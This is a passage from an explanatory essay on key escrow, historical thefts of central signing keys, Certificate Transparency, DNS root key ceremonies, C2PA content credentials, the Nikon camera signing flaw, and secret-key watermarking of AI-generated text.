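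In March 1997 Britain's trade department proposed a similar scheme, which would license "trusted third parties" and ban unlicensed firms from offering encryption services to the public. People would still be able to encrypt privately, but a licensed firm would have to surrender a customer's key within one hour of a government demand (Akdeniz, Clarke and colleagues, *Cryptography and Liberty*, 1997). In the same month the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published guidelines on cryptography from which its members had removed an earlier endorsement of key escrow. Akdeniz and colleagues suspected that many governments feared what the United States could do with everyone's keys, because so much of the world's traffic passed through American networks.

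Britain had abandoned compulsory key deposit by 2000. The Electronic Communications Act of that year gave ministers no general power to make people deposit keys with others. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 instead let the authorities order a person to decrypt particular material or, in some cases, to hand over the key. It exempted keys used only for signatures.

### Keys that keep secrets and keys that prove origin

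Abelson and colleagues had made the same distinction in section 2.2 of their report. Some recovery schemes would have archived every key a person owned, including the ones for signing documents. The researchers wrote that there are "simply no legitimate uses" for recovering a signature key.

Someone who loses the key to an encrypted archive loses the archive, but losing a signing key doesn't affect anything already signed, because other people check those signatures with the public key. The issuer revokes the lost key and certifies a new one with the same privileges. The police have no use for a signing key, since it doesn't decrypt anything. A custodian's copy could only help someone impersonate the owner, and its existence would weaken every signature, because an owner who regretted signing a document could claim that the custodian had signed it.

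This carries over almost unchanged to content credentials. If a company loses the key with which it signs images, people can still check its old images, and the company can sign new ones with a new key. It also holds for agent identifiers. An agent that has lost its key may be unable to log in for a few hours while its host arranges another, but no past record becomes unreadable. In both cases a deposited copy would give the custodian the power to forge and bring very little in return. (Identity escrow doesn't require a copy of anyone's signing key.)

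A secret-key watermark proves origin, as a signature does, but nobody can check it without the secret key. Suppose a company loses its watermark key on June 1. It can choose another key the same day and mark new texts with it, but nobody can detect the watermark in the texts it produced earlier. The company can't mark those texts again either, because the copies are in other people's inboxes and on their websites.

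Abelson and colleagues accepted that recovery could be useful for keys to "irreproducible stored data". They meant encrypted business records, but much the same applies to old watermarked content. So the risk of loss, which they rejected as a reason to deposit signature keys, is still an argument for depositing watermark keys.

A company can back up its own key, so an outside custodian helps only if the company goes bankrupt, refuses to cooperate or deliberately loses the key. A business that encrypts its accounts wants to be able to read them later, but a company accused over something its model wrote might prefer that nobody could test the text. Like Micali's criminal, it might deposit a worthless number from the start. The custodian can check for this by generating some text with the company's public service and testing it with the deposited key, but that would not catch a company that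 used a different key for some of its customers. The EU's rule on handing over detectors when a provider closes addresses part of the same problem.

Depositing a watermark's secret key still carries the risk of forgery that led Abelson and colleagues to reject deposit for signature keys, since anyone who can check a secret-key watermark can also forge it. Akdeniz and colleagues warned that defence lawyers would accuse the state of fabricating messages with escrowed keys. A company could similarly accuse its custodian of fabricating text. Depositing each key only after the company had stopped using it would help a little, but a text carries no reliable date, so a dishonest custodian could mark new text with last year's key and claim that it was a year old. A court could rely on an old key only for texts that had demonstrably been stored, for example by an archive, before the custodian received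 the key.

Most of the practical objections from 1998 are weaker for watermark keys. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice, whereas Abelson and colleagues expected a hundred million internet users by 2000. Nobody needs a retired watermark key within two hours or in secret, so several custodians could keep pieces of it offline and release them only after a public hearing.

However, a watermark key concentrates more risk than a Clipper unit key did. The unit key exposed one device, while a watermark key covers everything a company's model wrote while the key was in use. Changing the key every month would limit the damage from a leak, but someone checking an undated text from the past five years would then have to try 60 keys, and each extra key would raise the risk of a false match.

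None of this applies to a public-key watermark. Its checking key is public, so any library can keep a copy, and there is no more reason to deposit its marking key than to deposit a signature key.

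## 2004 to 2024: stolen central keys and the repairs that followed

Abelson and colleagues had warned that a store of other people's keys would attract thieves. Clipper sold too poorly to test the warning, but companies went on to build many other systems that let one organisation vouch for, or listen to, millions of people. Intruders got into several of them. In three of the cases below, they misused keys that prove identity. In the other two, they broke into phone networks and reached the police wiretap systems, which have no single key to steal but give their operator similar power.

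### RSA's copies of its customers' secrets

A SecurID token is a small device that displays a new code every minute or so. An employee logging in from home types the code along with a password. The token computes the code from the time and a secret number called a seed, and the employer's server repeats the calculation with its own copy of the seed. Anyone with the seed can produce the same codes. RSA, which made the tokens, also had the seeds. Dark Reading reported that 40 million people used the devices and 250 million used a software version.

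In early 2011 intruders e-mailed low-level RSA employees a spreadsheet titled "2011 Recruitment plan". ITPro's *RSA hackers exploit Adobe flaw* describes how the file used a previously unknown flaw in Adobe Flash to install a remote-control program. The intruders then reached the SecurID files and sent them to an outside computer.

RSA told its customers on March 17 that it had spotted the attack in progress and that the intruders had taken "certain information" about SecurID. It said it was confident that this information did not allow a successful direct attack on a customer. The letter did not mention seeds, the secret keys behind the codes, but the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an American government inquiry, states that the thieves took them. On June 2, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in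 an attempted attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed shut off remote access and told all 133,000 employees to reset their passwords.

That October, RSA's chairman told Congress that the company knew of no other follow-on attack and that Lockheed had reported this one as unsuccessful (Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*). So the theft had one known target, though it put tens of millions of users at risk. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it still cost RSA's parent company $66 million in monitoring and replacement tokens. RSA found the theft quickly, but it had lost its customers' secrets and left them to judge their own danger from a vague letter.

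A manufacturer could delete each seed after delivering it, but a customer who lost its copy would then need new tokens. This is the same trade-off between loss and leakage as with the two custodians.

### DigiNotar and the false Google certificate

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued certificates for websites. Browsers accepted a certificate from any issuer on their trust lists, whatever website it named. DigiNotar, like every other issuer on those lists, could therefore issue a certificate for Google's website without Google's knowledge, and browsers would accept it.

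*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the DigiNotar break-in for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the company's web servers on June 17, 2011 and reached its certificate servers on July 1. The signing keys were in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on command without releasing the key. Staff switched keys on with smartcards, and at least some keys were on, so the intruder could order the module to sign without copying a key. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more.

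On July 19 DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records, and found that the two didn't match. They revoked the false certificates they could find and by the end of the month thought they had contained the problem, but they had missed one that covered all of Google's sites.

From August 4 someone used that certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google to people in Iran, probably by corrupting the directories that translate website names into numerical addresses. Many browsers check with the issuer whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it had not revoked, including numbers missing from its own records, as the technical standard then prescribed. It returned "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate, to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests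 came from Iran. The number of victims is uncertain because people can share an address or use more than one.

A Gmail user in Iran, not DigiNotar, revealed this attack. Forty-nine days after the intruder made the certificate, on August 28, the user posted a warning that Google's Chrome browser had displayed. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates, but a bank or newspaper without its own browser had no such protection.

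The intruder had tampered with records on DigiNotar's certificate servers. The logs were stored on the same servers, so a log with no sign of intrusion could not be trusted. Because nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trust lists. Its legitimate customers, including Dutch government services, had to find another issuer. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

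### The Microsoft key from 2016

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity server issues a token, which is a signed statement of who the user is. Microsoft's mail server checks the signature with a public key. Anyone who has the matching private key can make a token for any user.

In May 2023 a hacking group called Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board links to the Chinese government, began using tokens it had signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff had replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic alerts about the age of its keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's software for checking tokens did not distinguish consumer keys from business keys. The hackers could therefore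 open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations.

The group broke into selected mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on June 15, a month after the earliest break-in that Microsoft could identify. The intrusion may have begun earlier, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant records for only 30 days. The department had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for unusual activity. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log. Microsoft took until June 26 to realise that the tokens had not come from its own identity server.

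After Microsoft cancelled the key, any further use of it had to come from the thief, which made the group easier to track. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about the theft but, as of March 2024, did not know how or when it had happened. The same group had been inside Microsoft's network in 2021. If the group took the key then, nobody noticed for two years. The Board found no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions.

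The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that other cloud companies had controls it lacked. This favours central holders, or at least careful ones. A central holder can also repair some damage quickly. Microsoft locked the group out everywhere by cancelling one key, whereas RSA had to replace physical tokens. But a central holder attracts capable thieves. The Board reports that industry investigators link Storm-0558 to the RSA theft as well.

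### Wiretaps in Athens and America

Phone companies in many countries have equipment that copies a suspect's calls to the police. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) uses testimony to the Greek parliament to explain how intruders took over this equipment at Vodafone Greece.

Ericsson, which made the equipment, sold one piece of software that copied calls and another that recorded which wiretaps the phone company had authorised. An auditor could compare that record with the active wiretaps to find unauthorised ones. Vodafone received the copying software as part of an upgrade in 2003 but had not bought the other piece, so it had no record to compare with the active wiretaps.

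In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders added their own program to three of Vodafone's exchanges. The program used the copying software to send the calls of about 100 people to other mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. The program hid itself from the exchange's list of active software, and an operator who typed six spaces after a harmless command could switch off the log.

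On January 24, 2005, the intruders updated their program and accidentally stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault, found the program and told Vodafone on March 4, seven months after the intruders had installed it. Vodafone removed the program within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. Vodafone later lost access logs in an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' books. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote about the case, nobody had established who was responsible.

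The American case was bigger, but less is known about it. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several phone companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records, listened in on a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that they had breached at least nine American phone companies and dozens abroad, and had entered systems that store wiretap requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such requests to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

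Officials said the hackers had kept their access for "months or longer", according to SecureWorld (2024). In August 2026 SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) put the number of affected companies in the hundreds. T-Mobile found its intruders early and removed them by cutting a cable at a data centre.

The Athens case is good evidence that intruders can turn lawful wiretapping equipment against a government. Steven Bellovin and Matt Blaze both drew that lesson, as Spinellis noted in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, although they had helped write the 1997 report that predicted such abuse. Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence, because the hackers would have had good reason to break into phone companies even if no wiretap systems had existed. Officials told Fortune (2024) that they thought the group wanted broad access to the networks. The networks also had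 other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government received a warning about their "perilous" state four years ago.

### Why the cases give no rate of theft

These cases show that thieves do obtain or misuse central keys, even at security companies. They aren't enough to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many central keys are still safe or how many thefts remain undiscovered.

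The second number could be large, because so many of the discoveries depended on luck. If the Athens intruders had tested their update properly, or the State Department had bought a cheaper licence, the intrusions might have lasted much longer. Coviello cited a study by the phone company Verizon, which could include only breaches that somebody had noticed, and outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of those.

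The cases also don't show that divided keys are safer, since they include no comparable group of divided keys. The argument for dividing keys is mainly that an attacker is less likely to compromise several independent custodians than one, so it depends on whether the custodians are actually independent.

These cases suggest that comparing records could reveal misuse sooner. DigiNotar found its first false certificates by comparing what it had issued with what it had meant to issue. Microsoft recognised the forged tokens because its identity server had not issued them. Vodafone lacked the list it needed for the same kind of check. But in each case only the company, or its supplier, could make the comparison.

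### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency opens that comparison to everybody. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, all at Google, published the specification in 2013. Chrome has required it for all new certificates from publicly trusted issuers since 2018, and Apple adopted a similar rule later that year. It works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft to several public logs, which different organisations run.
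2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours.
3. The issuer puts the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate unless it has valid timestamps from at least two logs.
5. Website owners, or monitoring services that they use, search the logs for certificates in their names.

The logs would be of little use if an operator could delete an entry unnoticed, so each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together to get AB and the last two to get CD. Hashing AB and CD together gives a single number, the root, which the operator signs and publishes. Changing or deleting any certificate would change the root.

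To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the number AB. The checker hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get CD, combines that with AB and compares the result with the published root. A proof takes two numbers in a log of four certificates and one more each time the log doubles, so a log with a billion certificates needs about 30.

A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four certificates to eight. The new root is the hash of the old root and a number that summarises the four new certificates. The operator supplies that number, so anyone who kept the old root can recompute the new one. If the operator had removed A, the result would not match the operator's new root.

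A thief who broke into an issuer like DigiNotar today would have to log a fake Google certificate for Chrome to accept it, and Google could then see it in about a day instead of 49. A similar case occurred in September 2015, when Chrome already required logging for one class of certificates. Symantec, then a large issuer, made an unauthorised certificate for Google's main site, and Google found it in the logs and announced it four days later. The logs also let outsiders check Symantec's own account. Its first audit reported 23 improper test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec then admitted to over 2,000 others.

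But a log only helps if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian issuer Fina made twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a directory service run by the American company Cloudflare. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. Fina said it had made the certificates by mistake during internal tests. Microsoft's software trusted Fina, though Chrome and Firefox didn't.

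A dishonest operator could also show one version of a log to Iranian users and another to Google. The two signed roots would prove the fraud, but only if somebody compared them. Each log also has its own signing key, which thieves can steal. In May 2020 intruders reached the key of a log run by the issuer DigiCert. Browser makers stopped accepting new timestamps from that log, and issuers used other logs. The theft did little damage because a log's key can't issue certificates.

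Public logging would not have helped RSA, because a thief who has a seed can compute codes without anyone issuing anything that could be logged. It would not help with a watermark's stolen secret key either, for the same reason. Microsoft could in theory publish every login token, but this would reveal who logs in and when. Logging suits certificates because they are already public, and it would also suit the certificates behind content credentials, whose issuers appear on the C2PA trust list.

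### The key ceremonies for the DNS root

Logs reveal misuse after it has begun. The other repair is meant to prevent any one person or office from using a key alone. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, translates names into numerical addresses. Its top level, the root, has had digital signatures since 2010. These signatures authenticate the keys of domains such as .org or .fr, which are used to authenticate the names below them. Software that checks the signatures comes with the root's public key. Anyone with the matching private key could, in principle, forge an entry for any name.

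ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, looks after this key. It keeps copies in hardware security modules at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. When ICANN set up the system, it chose 21 volunteers from the internet community worldwide. Each site had seven "crypto officers", at least three of whom had to take part before anyone could use the key. The other seven volunteers each held a smartcard with one share of the secret that decrypts the backups. Any five of them could restore the key if both sites lost it. The original seven cardholders came from Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States.

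If each shareholder independently has a 1% yearly chance of losing a card and a 1% chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example, the chance that too few cards remain is about 1 in 29,000. The chance that five cards leak is about 1 in 500 million, and a thief would still need the encrypted backup.

ICANN normally holds a ceremony four times a year, streams it on the internet and publishes the script. In outline:

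1. ICANN's staff and the officers enter a guarded room. Different members of staff open two safes, one containing the modules and the other containing deposit boxes.
2. At least three officers unlock their boxes with keys they have brought from home and take out smartcards in numbered, tamper-evident bags. They compare the numbers with the record of the last ceremony.
3. The staff start a laptop that has no hard disk or network connection, and those present check the hash of its software.
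4. The officers' cards activate a module.
5. The staff load a request from Verisign, the company that signs the root's everyday contents with a separate key. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the request, and everyone compares it with the one on the screen.
6. The module signs Verisign's public keys for the next quarter. The staff switch it off, seal the equipment in new bags and lock it away.

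The arrangement prevents a single employee or officer from using the key secretly. It protects less against ICANN as a whole, because the modules and the officers' cards are both in ICANN's buildings. In February 2020 a safe's lock failed, and ICANN postponed a ceremony while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home, so several sent ICANN the keys to the boxes holding their cards, and staff opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. ICANN did both openly and for good reasons, but the two events show that someone in control of the building could get at the cards without the officers' consent, though not easily without leaving traces. Both buildings are also in the United States, so the officers' varied nationalities would not stop an American court order.

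The ceremonies also don't control what the root contains, because they certify Verisign's key and Verisign then signs the directory entries without the officers. A thief with Verisign's key could forge entries until the key's certification expired, and the officers could do nothing about an error in the directory itself.

Witnesses also can't see inside the modules. The root's signature scheme uses no random number, so its signatures can't carry the subliminal channel that Simmons found in ElGamal signatures. But the witnesses have to trust the manufacturer's claim that the module picked the key at random and didn't keep a hidden copy.

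The officers can do their job because the key is rarely used. Three people can travel to Virginia to approve a few months of signatures, but they could not approve every picture that an AI company produces. A company could instead hold a ceremony for a master key that certifies its everyday signing keys, but it would still need to protect the everyday keys in some other way, as Verisign does.

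## 2021 to 2026: signed content credentials and the list of trusted signers

A content credential applies the methods behind website certificates to pictures, videos and other files. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to write a common format, and C2PA released a draft that September. Since anyone can check a credential, the power to abuse the system lies mostly with the signers and whoever decides which certificate issuers go on the trust list.

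### Signing a photograph and checking it

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the example of someone taking a picture with a camera that supports the format. In outline:

1. The camera writes a set of statements, called assertions, about the picture, such as which camera took it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the credential, and adds the hash as another assertion. This ties the credential to one particular picture.
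3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a "claim" and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the date and time.
5. It embeds all this in the file, along with a chain of certificates. The first certificate says whose public key this is, the next vouches for the issuer of the first, and so on up to an issuer on the trust list.

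Checking software tests the hashes and the signature, then follows the certificate chain. C2PA calls a credential "valid" if the signature and hashes are correct, and "trusted" only if the chain also leads to an issuer that the software accepts. Anyone with some technical skill can make a valid credential at home, so the software relies on the list to decide which signers to trust.

The time-stamp matters because certificates expire. Suppose a camera's certificate is valid only during 2026, and the camera signs a picture that June. Software that checks the picture in 2030 accepts it because the time-stamp shows that the camera signed it while the certificate was valid. Without a time-stamp, the software has to use the current date, so it rejects the picture.

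A trusted credential is evidence of how a product behaved, but it doesn't show that the scene was genuine or who pressed the shutter. Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises a talk by Scott Perry, who advised C2PA on its governance. Perry explained that C2PA takes responsibility for statements that come from the product, such as "camera took picture", but leaves statements such as "I took the picture" to other groups.

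AI companies sign files in the same format. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a web page that checks a file for Claude's credential within the visitor's browser, so nobody has to upload a private file. Anthropic says the credential does not identify the user. A visitor can confirm this for the readable part of the credential, but some signature schemes that C2PA allows use random numbers, which a signer could use to hide a message in the way Simmons described.

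### How a company gets permission to sign

C2PA's steering committee has the final say over the trust list, and a task force runs the "conformance programme" that decides who may sign. The programme opened in June 2025. To have its camera or AI tool sign files, a company fills in a form, signs a legal agreement with C2PA and describes how the product makes and stores its keys and resists misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA adds the products it accepts to a public list, and their makers can then get certificates from a listed issuer. SSL.com, one such issuer, provides certificates for real use only after this approval, according to its *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

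Each certificate states one of two levels of assurance, depending on the product's security. At the launch, companies assessed themselves. Perry said that C2PA could not yet enforce the requirements but planned independent assessments. To join the list in 2025, a company therefore had to make detailed promises and sign a contract, but did not have to pass an inspection.

Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's published policy can apply to become a listed issuer, according to C2PA (2025). C2PA froze its older, interim list on January 1, 2026, but software may still accept that list's certificates if it shows users the difference. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that C2PA's Verify website kept using the old list after the freeze.

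Software that checks credentials under the C2PA specification must accept the issuers on C2PA's list, but it should also let users add others, and it may let them keep an "address book" of individual signers they know. A small newspaper could publish its own certificate and ask readers to add it. Few readers would probably do so, so the default list still largely determines which signers are trusted.

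If C2PA loses confidence in an issuer, it can set a date after which the issuer's certificates no longer count. Pictures with earlier time-stamps still pass verification. This is less disruptive than when browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar and all its honest customers had to find another issuer.

### Choosing the date of a revocation

An issuer can also revoke one signer's certificate, for example after a theft. C2PA's rules are meant to keep pictures signed before the revocation valid. When it signs a picture, the camera can get a time-stamp, check with the issuer that its certificate is still good, and store the issuer's signed answer in the file. Unlike watermarked text, the picture then has a reliable date. The time-stamp comes from somebody else, so a thief who copies the camera's key can't backdate a forgery.

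The issuer has to choose a revocation date. Suppose a thief copies a key on March 1 and the owner notices on May 1. If the issuer dates the revocation May 1, the thief's forgeries from March and April still pass. If it dates the revocation March 1, software that checks with the issuer rejects the forgeries, but also rejects every genuine picture the owner signed in those two months.

Even with the earlier date, software wouldn't catch every forgery. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software may rely on the issuer's statement, stored in the file, that the certificate was good, and a forgery made in April could contain a genuine statement from April. Checking with the issuer again is optional because the request can reveal which picture someone is looking at. The software also doesn't have to check whether the time-stamping authority's certificate has been revoked, so a thief with that authority's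 key as well as a camera's could still backdate forgeries.

### Nikon's flying pug

Nikon (2025) announced its "Authenticity Service" for the Z6III camera on August 27, 2025, which let owners request a certificate through the company's cloud service and load it onto the camera. Nikon confirmed a serious flaw eight days later.

The photographer Adam Horshack had found the vulnerability in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the user can choose an existing file as the first shot, and that the camera signed the result without checking where that file came from. Horshack first got the camera to sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate. He then generated an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw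 format and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III. The certified camera produced an exact copy of the AI image with a valid signature.

Nikon suspended the service and later that month told users that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, which included those behind the credentials on genuine pictures. It said their existing credentials "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance." Nikon couldn't use time-stamps to keep the credentials from before a safe date, because the camera had had the flaw since the service began, and nothing in the signatures distinguished real pictures from fakes.

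The revocation was also slow to take effect. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud, so an owner who stayed offline could keep signing photos. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates unless the user changed a setting. When Horshack changed it, his forgeries failed the check, and he asked the developers of one popular tool to make the revocation check automatic. heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the fakes. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. Almost a year later, on August 25, 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported that the service was still off.

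The weakness was in what the key's owner let the machine sign, and nobody had stolen a key. DigiNotar had the same weakness, since the intruder there simply ordered a secure module to sign. Some cameras protect their keys with a dedicated chip. Leica adds one to the motherboard, according to The Phoblographer, and *Caim 1 camera aims to prove footage is genuine* (Templado, 2026) describes a planned camera whose makers intend to build one in. A chip makes a key harder to copy, but it would not have stopped Horshack if the camera's software had still sent the pug image to the chip for signing.

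### Keys in cameras and keys on servers

The Nikon case shows two drawbacks of keeping signing keys in devices. An attacker can own the device and experiment on it in private for weeks, as Blaze did with the Clipper card, and the company can't be sure of reaching every device when something goes wrong. A company that signs on its own servers can watch for odd requests, fix a fault in one place and stop signing within minutes.

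However, a thief who steals a server's key can forge anything in the company's name, as with Microsoft's key from 2016, whereas if each camera has its own key, a stolen one compromises only that camera. Separate keys did not help with the flaw in the Z6III, which affected every certified camera because they all ran the same software. Signing on a server also means uploading each picture, which may be slow or dangerous for a photographer in a war zone.

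A camera is better placed than its maker's server to confirm that a picture came through a lens, because the server has no direct way to check. An AI company can confirm on its own servers what its model has just produced, so it has little reason to put its signing key in customers' hands.

Separate keys reduce photographers' privacy. If every camera has its own key, anyone can collect the pictures that match an anonymous picture's key and look for clues to the photographer. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, discusses two remedies. Many cameras could share a key, but the theft of that key would discredit them all. Kherraz prefers to give each camera a set of keys and have it choose one at random for every picture.

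The set of keys would have to be large. Suppose a camera has 100 keys and its owner has published 200 pictures under their own name. An anonymous picture from the same camera then has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of sharing a key with at least one of them. With 10,000 keys the chance falls to 2%, but an issuer would have to certify all 10,000.

### Marking what is real

Kherraz's main proposal is to sign genuine recordings instead of concentrating on marks for AI images and sound. Marks on AI output are of limited use unless nearly every provider adds them, and people can run their own models that add none. Cameras and microphones come from fewer companies, so governments could regulate them more easily. Kherraz makes an exception for text, which doesn't come from a sensor.

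In the strictest version, a chip signs the data as soon as the camera converts the sensor's electrical signal into numbers. This would have blocked Horshack's method, because a file from a memory card never passes through the sensor. But cameras then sharpen, colour and compress the picture, and each of these steps breaks the signature, so viewers would have to compare the finished picture with the signed original. Kherraz also suggests signing inside the image processor, after some of these steps, which is more practical but again requires trusting the camera's software.

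A forger can also photograph a screen. Kherraz suggests recording depth, since a screen is flat and most scenes aren't. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* already includes a depth check, though as of December 2026 it covers only still pictures.

Kherraz cites Blu-ray as a precedent, since its licensing body gives players their own keys and can revoke them on future discs. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because hackers extracted Blu-ray keys from player software within about a year of the format's launch, and a forger needs only one working camera key to sign fakes until somebody notices.

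Kherraz is right that removal does less harm under this scheme. Stripping the signature from a real photograph removes only the proof that it is real, whereas stripping the mark from an AI image removes the warning that it is fake. The difficulty is how viewers will judge the many genuine pictures that were never signed.

### People and pictures left without credentials

Removing a credential takes no skill. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose one. C2PA's answer is to store a copy of the credential online and find it again using either a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, a set of features that survives small changes. This helps when a credential is lost by accident, but someone determined to remove it can attack the watermark too, and somebody has to keep the online store running.

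Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that viewers can hold missing credentials against a picture. People with old phones, and dissidents who avoid signing for their safety, could then find it harder to be believed. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA, in its own study of possible harms, accepts that the system could contribute to "enforced suppression of speech".

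C2PA replies that using the format is voluntary and that creators should be able to remove sensitive details. A dissident can also use an approved camera or app without registering as a signer, because C2PA approves products rather than people. These are good answers as long as the choice remains voluntary, but they would not protect anyone from a government or platform that required credentials that include names.

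Small manufacturers can use the specification for free but face a different obstacle, because only approved products can get certificates from listed issuers, and C2PA says that prices vary by issuer and level of assurance. Photographers may also have to pay. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has opened its service to individuals under a paid licence. Brecher adds in *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* that Sony sells two subscriptions and supports only selected cameras. A free camera app could spare photographers that cost, but its developer would still need C2PA's approval.

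### Whose list?

Another complaint is that American companies have too much influence over C2PA. Four of its six founders were American, and the other two, Arm and the BBC, are British. In 2025, Perry described the membership as all the major technology companies except Apple. However, Sony, a Japanese company, has sat on the steering committee since March 2022 and was its co-chair in December 2026. Perry also expected C2PA's specification to become an international ISO standard, though the standard would govern the format and not who gets onto the list of trusted signers.

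Foreign governments that distrust the committee can still check signatures without its permission. They can also write their own software and decide which issuers it accepts. To conform to C2PA's specification, that software must accept every issuer C2PA has listed, but it can also accept others.

The European Union has trusted lists of issuers for electronic signatures, and C2PA cites them as a model for its own list. The EU lists are mainly for signatures on documents, but the C2PA specification lets software that checks credentials accept document-signing certificates from additional lists. A European regulator could therefore build on the existing lists if it wanted a separate set of trusted signers for pictures.

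The IPTC, a London-based standards body for news organisations, keeps a list of verified publishers, to which it has added Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, Norway's NTB and Ireland's RTÉ, among others. Under its policy, updated in November 2026, the IPTC confirms who a publisher is and a separate certificate authority certifies the publisher's key, so neither can add a publisher alone. The rules also exclude any supplier's certificate that signs for several organisations because, the IPTC explains, listing it would make all of them verified publishers.

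The IPTC list helps software identify which newsroom vouches for a picture, which a camera's credential does not show. A reader in Oslo may have more reason to trust NTB's signature than a camera maker's, but the reader's software will accept NTB's signature as trusted only if it includes the IPTC list.

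## 2022 to 2026: watermarks that only the key holder can check

Content credentials are stored in metadata, which is lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into an e-mail. Google and Anthropic therefore mark text with secret-key watermarks, which are part of the wording itself.

### Aaronson's proposal

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, proposed a way to mark text without changing what the model tends to write. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the company's server picks a word at random according to those probabilities. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* describes replacing the randomness with numbers computed from the last few words and a key that only OpenAI would know. Someone with the key can then score every short run of words in a text and check whether the total is suspiciously high.

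If the model gives several words the same probability, the server picks the one with the highest score. Unequal probabilities require a more general rule, which Aaronson calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Each word gets a number r between 0 and 1, and the server picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. For example, if "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.6, "overcast" wins by 0.31 to 0.28. Averaged over all possible keys, "overcast" wins exactly 60% of the time, which matches the probability the model gave it. The scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, by contrast, pushes the model towards half of the vocabulary.

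Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. The mark survived if someone inserted a few words or rearranged some sentences, but Aaronson conceded that it would not survive if another AI paraphrased the text.

OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the archive. Aaronson thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but the search results could reveal how other people had been using the model. A match also can't prove that a text came from the model if anyone might have written the same thing, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

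### A tournament between words

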